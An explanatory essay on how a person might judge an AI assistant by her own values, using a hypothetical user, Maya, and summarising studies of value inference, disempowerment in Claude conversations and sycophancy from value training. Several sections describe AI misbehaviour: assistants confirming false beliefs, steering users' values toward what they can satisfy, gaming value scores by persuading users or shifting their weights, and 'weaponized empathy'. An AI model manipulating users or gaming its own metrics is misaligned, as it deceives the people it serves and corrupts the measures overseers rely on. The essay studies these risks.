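When Anthropic published its interviews, it announced that it would also study whether Claude makes people's lives better over time in the ways they want, starting with a small group of Claude users. Following them would show whether their lives improved, but not whether Claude was the cause. The company could get closer to an answer by randomly giving some of them a version that asks what a task is for before helping with it.

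## How a person's values could be used to judge an AI assistant

Maya can't tell from a trial's average results whether an AI assistant is good for her. She could try to find out by using the values she cares about to compare her life with and without it. The procedure below illustrates one way to do this, but it isn't an established test.

1. Before she starts using the assistant, Maya divides 100 points among her values and writes down why each one matters to her.
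2. If a program has inferred a profile of her values from her messages, she looks at the evidence for it and corrects the mistakes.
3. Every month, she scores how far she has realised each value and notes a few facts, such as free weekends and months of rent saved.
4. She compares her scores with an estimate of what they would have been without the assistant.
5. After a year, she divides the points again. If her priorities have changed, she tries to work out why.

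Keeping the monthly record mostly takes discipline. It is much harder to infer her priorities correctly, to estimate how her life would otherwise have gone, and to explain why she now wants different things.

### Can a model tell a value from a surface preference?

An assistant that learns Maya's priorities from her choices can get them wrong. Suppose she has always chosen suppliers who let her cancel at any time over those who wanted a two-year contract. By chance, the flexible suppliers all wrote chatty e-mails and the others wrote formal ones. The assistant could conclude that she values freedom or that she likes chatty e-mails, since either would explain every choice it has seen.

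Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a test around this problem in *Deep Value Benchmark*. A model first sees a series of choices in which a value and a surface feature always appear together. It then has to predict a choice in which they no longer do. Maya's version would look like this.

| | Option A | Option B | Maya's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past choices | Flexible contract, chatty e-mail | Two-year contract, formal e-mail | Always A |
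| Test question | Flexible contract, formal e-mail | Two-year contract, chatty e-mail | The model predicts |

The score is the share of test questions in which the model's prediction follows the value. Guessing at random would give 0.5.

The test used six moral duties, such as justice and keeping faith with others, and five of Schwartz's values. The team kept only surface features that people had rated as shallow, such as formal or informal language. It gave each model 5, 20 or 40 past choices before each test question.

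The nine models were released by OpenAI, Google and Meta in 2024 or 2025. They followed the surface feature about 70 per cent of the time, which gave them an average score of 0.30, and all nine scored below chance. Larger models did slightly worse overall, and showing the models more examples made almost no difference. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, while telling them outright to go by the deeper value raised it only to 0.33.

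Despite these scores, the models accurately matched options to values when the researchers told them which values were at stake. They did badly at working out the value from the choices alone, but this isn't quite an error of logic, because the past choices fit both explanations equally well. People predicted the matching choice 91 per cent of the time, but they already knew which value the user preferred, so the human checks don't settle how hard the task is.

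Real choices are also less misleading than those in the benchmark. Maya has probably dealt with a few flexible suppliers who wrote formally, and those exceptions would help a model separate the two explanations. Newer models may also do better. The benchmark didn't test freedom, joy or status, but it is still a good reason for caution about inferring values from behaviour. An assistant could avoid the problem by asking Maya whether she'd sign a flexible contract with a supplier who wrote stiff e-mails.

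### Letting the person correct the profile

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested whether an AI model could infer people's values from casual conversation. Twenty people in their twenties chatted for about a month with a chatbot called Day. A model then used the chats to answer Schwartz's 57-question values survey on each person's behalf, and the researchers compared its answers with the person's own.

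The two sets of answers matched moderately well. The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. When participants compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own answers. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about half to nine in ten. Yet 13 participants were convinced by the end of the study that AI can understand human values, so people can believe this and still prefer their own account.

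Maya could easily miss an error that flatters her. She already thinks of herself as independent, so a profile that exaggerated her love of freedom would probably look right to her.

Participants could also see a map of the topics they had discussed, with the evidence behind it. Some objected that the model gave too much weight to things they had merely happened to mention. Maya would have the same problem, because she writes to the assistant mostly about what is going wrong. If she complains about the rent every month just because it is due, a model may wrongly infer that security matters most to her.

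She should therefore divide her points before she sees any profile, so that it can't influence her answers. A large difference between her answers and the profile is worth asking about, because she may have left something out or the model may have misread her.

### Maya's practice with and without an assistant

Suppose Maya has run her practice for a year with an assistant that books patients, chases unpaid bills and suggests which work to accept. Her income is steadier than it would have been without the assistant, but she has a little less control over her hours because it fills gaps in her diary. The "without" column is her estimate of how the year would have gone if she had done this work herself.

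| | Weight before | Weight after a year | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.40 | 0.25 | 9 | 8 |
| Joy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 7 | 7 |
| Security | 0.25 | 0.40 | 3 | 5 |
| Status | 0.10 | 0.10 | 5 | 5 |
| **Score with old weights** | | | **6.60** | **6.70** |
| **Score with new weights** | | | **5.70** | **6.25** |

With her old weights, the assistant improves her score by 0.10. With her new ones, it improves it by 0.55. The assistant has done exactly the same things for her in both cases, so the extra 0.45 comes entirely from the change in her priorities. Because only freedom and security differ between the columns, the gain is

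2 × w(security) − 1 × w(freedom)

This is positive whenever security has more than half the weight of freedom, as it does in both sets of weights. Maya can therefore be fairly confident that the assistant has helped, if her estimates are right and it hasn't affected anything she left off the list. She can't tell how much it has helped until she decides which weights to use.

Her life scores higher with the assistant under either set of weights. But if she mixed the two sets, comparing 6.60 (old weights, without the assistant) with 6.25 (new weights, with the assistant), she would wrongly conclude that it had made her life worse.

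#### Estimating life without the assistant

Maya never lived through the year without the assistant, so she can't observe those scores. She could get some evidence by tossing a coin each month to decide whether to use it. But the overall difference is far too small to detect this way. Suppose her monthly total typically varies by half a point for unrelated reasons. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 0.10, she would need *n* months of each kind, where

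2.8 × 0.5 × √(2 ÷ n) = 0.10

This gives 392 months with the assistant and 392 without, about 65 years in total. Trials such as the British one avoid this problem by averaging over many people.

The separate scores are more useful. If her security score typically varies by one point from month to month, about five months with the assistant and five without it should be enough to detect a difference of two points. Even then, one month can affect the next. If she uses the assistant in March but not in April, money it helped her collect in March would still pay April's rent, making April's security score too high. Her control over her hours is easier to test because she notices the change within days.

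Her estimate also depends on who would otherwise have done the work. She may rate the assistant much higher if she would have spent the year doing the bills herself at midnight than if a bookkeeper would have done them.

### Why did her priorities change?

Maya may have a good reason for caring more about security. Perhaps she was ill for three weeks in November and realised she had never worked out how much a month without patients would cost her. Or perhaps the assistant sends her a chart of her bank balance every morning, and she has started to judge her days by it. In both cases, the weight for security rises from 0.25 to 0.40.

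*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a change of values that a person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by outside pressure or manipulation. One sign of an improvement is that the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. The change prompted by Maya's illness would pass this test because the illness showed her a risk she had overlooked. The change prompted by the chart would probably fail, unless the chart also taught her something she hadn't known.

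Edelman and colleagues also describe *value collapse*, in which people drift from what they originally cared about towards narrower goals that are easy to optimise. Maya originally wanted to know that she and her daughter could stay in their home. If she now judges her security by whether a line on a chart is rising, she could keep pursuing that rise long after she was sure of being able to pay the rent.

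Her explanation may not be reliable, though. People are good at finding reasons for what they already want, and the assistant may have supplied hers. She could check her notes from the start of the year to see whether the change followed her illness or the first charts. She could also turn the charts off for two months and divide the points again. If security fell back to about 0.25, the charts were probably responsible. If it stayed at 0.40, she would have learned less, because the charts could still be influencing her after she stopped seeing them.

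If she endorses the change, she can reasonably judge the assistant by her new weights. If she thinks the charts caused it, she should use her old weights. If she can't decide, she can say only that the assistant improved her score by somewhere between 0.10 and 0.55.

### Could an assistant steer people's values?

An assistant may steer people towards values that are easy for it to satisfy. Maya's assistant is good for her security and slightly bad for her freedom, so it looks better the more she cares about security. This steering could happen without anyone intending it, just because the assistant talks mostly about the things it can help with.

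*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind of influence. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that she has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't authentically hers, or acts against her own values. It uses Schwartz's definition of values.

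A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each problem. They also looked for signs that the problem had occurred, such as regret.

| Problem | What creates the potential for it | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms or encourages false beliefs | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user leaves moral judgements to the assistant | None found |
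| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions that depend on her values | 0.018% |

Severe potential was also rare. It was most common for distorted beliefs, where it appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, and each of the other two forms appeared in at least one in 10,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one problem, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. So Maya has more reason to be careful when she asks what to say to her old classmate than when she asks for help with a spreadsheet.

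In some of the cases with signs of harm, people had sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant wrote, then regretted it. Some said the message "wasn't me". Maya should worry about something similar, since a well-written message can still express someone else's priorities.

The study is much weaker evidence about gradual changes in values. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't have seen someone's priorities shift over a year, and a person who has fully adopted new values may not regret anything. Finding no distorted value judgements is therefore little reassurance. But a conversation with the potential for harm doesn't necessarily cause any, and many people who ask whether they were wrong to shout at a brother just want a second opinion.

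There are also reasons to treat the exact rates with caution. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and a Claude model classified the conversations. More than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The researchers expect the rates to differ for other assistants.

Developers can also change an assistant's influence without meaning to. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models to express particular values from a list of 15, including empathy, honesty and curiosity. Training a model to express one value often changed how much it expressed others. Training for any of the values also made the models more human-like in their language, more validating and more sycophantic (inclined to flatter or agree with the user). The models were fairly small,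 and the team studied what they wrote but didn't measure its effect on people. Still, a company that trains an assistant to be curious about Maya's plans may also get one that praises them too readily.

Human advisers also influence people's priorities. A good accountant would make Maya think more about money, and she might thank him for it. So influence alone isn't a reason to reject an assistant. Recording her priorities at the start, and asking why they changed, at least gives her a chance to notice influence she wouldn't accept.

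### When the score becomes the target

If a company trained its assistant to raise people's value scores, the scores might stop measuring how well their lives were going. The assistant could raise Maya's total by helping her, by persuading her to give higher ratings, or by changing her weights.

Which way the assistant steered Maya would depend on what the company rewarded. With the assistant, Maya scores 8 for freedom and 5 for security. If the company rewarded her total, the assistant's reward would rise by 0.3 for every 0.1 of weight that moved from security to freedom. If the company rewarded the difference the assistant made, its reward would rise by 0.3 for every 0.1 that moved from freedom to security, though neither shift would improve her life.

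Users' ratings already show a milder version of this problem. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that people had rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which people seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were lower than average when people seemed to have acted against their values, probably because many of them had noticed and regretted it. A company that trained an assistant only on such ratings could reward harms that users don't notice.

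Companies don't usually train on raw ratings alone, so the team also tested a *preference model*, which developers use in training to predict which answers people would prefer. The team wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select among them. This made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. That is better than the ratings would suggest, but it means the preference model offered little protection.

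One remedy is to use value scores only to evaluate an assistant, not to train it. Another is to fix the weights in advance and include facts that the assistant can't change by talking, such as how many evenings Maya worked. But a company that advertises good scores still has a reason to optimize for them, and fixed weights don't account for people changing their minds for good reasons. Maya has less reason to worry if she keeps the score to herself.

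### Who writes the list, and who can read it?

Applying a fixed list of values to everyone can be paternalistic. If an assistant scores everyone on rest, it might keep telling Maya to stop reading about wound care on Friday evenings, even though she loves it. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person may authorise an assistant to hold her to her own long-term goals, but that others shouldn't define or enforce those goals for her.

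Letting Maya write the list avoids most of this problem, but she left company off her own list and was lonely for months. The assistant could point out that she hasn't mentioned friends and ask whether she wants to keep track of them. If she says no, it should drop the subject. In the same way, an assistant could mention a vacancy at another hospital to her older colleague, even though the colleague ranks freedom near the bottom.

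Some limits must apply whatever values the user lists. Sharma and colleagues otherwise want people to discover their own values, but they think immediate safety should come before empowerment when someone is in acute crisis. This exception is reasonable because people can agree on preventing serious harm much more easily than on a full account of the good life.

A profile of someone's values is also sensitive, because it shows what she fears losing and which arguments would persuade her. A lender who knew that Maya had become anxious about security could sell her an expensive loan by promising peace of mind. Values are linked to how people vote, so the profile would give clues to her politics too. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which an AI system uses its apparent understanding of a person to deceive or misdirect her.

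Maya can reduce the risk by keeping her weights and monthly scores in a notebook and giving the assistant only the instructions it needs, such as "no patients after five on weekdays". This also keeps the assistant from grading its own work. But it can't fully protect her, because her messages may still reveal much of what is in the notebook. The model in Yun's study inferred people's values from ordinary chat about their days.

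### What should an assistant try to serve?

Suppose Maya asks her assistant to fill her empty Saturday appointments. An assistant built to satisfy stated preferences would fill them. This approach respects her choice and gives developers something easy to measure, since people can say which of two answers they prefer. Its main weakness is that a stated preference doesn't reveal the reason behind it. Edelman and colleagues point out that someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. Maya may want to work on Saturdays because she enjoys it, because the rent is late, or because her old classmate is fully booked.

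They argue that writing values as plain text doesn't solve this either. An assistant told to "be helpful" could reasonably give a student the answers to a take-home exam, or refuse so that the student learns. They instead propose models that record why a value matters and how it applies in different situations. For Maya, "freedom" might become "staying with a frightened patient as long as she needs" and "being home for supper". The assistant could then ask whether she would rather open on Saturdays or raise her fees.

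The evidence for this approach comes mostly from a method that Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed for group decisions. In interviews with an AI model, people describe what they pay attention to when making a difficult choice. They then judge which values are wiser in a particular situation. In one case, they considered how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl thinking about an abortion. Of a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent thought both the process and the result were fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest.

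That is a good result on a divisive subject, and it suggests that people can get past slogans when asked the right questions. It doesn't show that an assistant improves a person's life by knowing her values in this form. Klingefjord also co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*, which describes the approach as "still mostly theoretical". The method also leaves out things people want only as a means to something else, such as wealth. Maya wants rent money only as a means, but she could lose the practice if an assistant ignored it.

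Laukkonen and colleagues want assistants to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They note that preferences and well-being often diverge, for example when people prefer flattery to the truth. Since it takes years to see whether a life has gone better, they suggest looking for early signs. A rise in a person's sense of autonomy, competence and relatedness soon after she uses an assistant might predict later well-being. Maya could answer a few questions about these after a month of Saturday appointments, long before she knew whether the practice would last.

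The suggestion is based on self-determination theory. Researchers would have to follow users of AI assistants for years to find out whether these early signs predict anything, and Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that such data are hard to collect.

The signs could also mislead. Maya may feel competent because the assistant does her accounts, then find she can't do them herself when it breaks down. Laukkonen and colleagues therefore also suggest checking whether an assistant helps people build the skills to do a task alone, or at least to supervise it. But Maya may not want to be good at accounts. Sharma and colleagues don't count such cases as disempowering, and compare them to losing the ability to navigate by the stars after getting satellite navigation. They would worry only if she lost a skill she needs to see her situation accurately, judge what matters to her or act on it. Deciding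 which patients to accept probably takes such a skill, unlike reconciling receipts.

Relatedness has a similar problem. If Maya talks to the assistant every evening, she may report feeling closer to someone while seeing less of her friends. A useful questionnaire would ask separately about closeness to people and closeness to the assistant.
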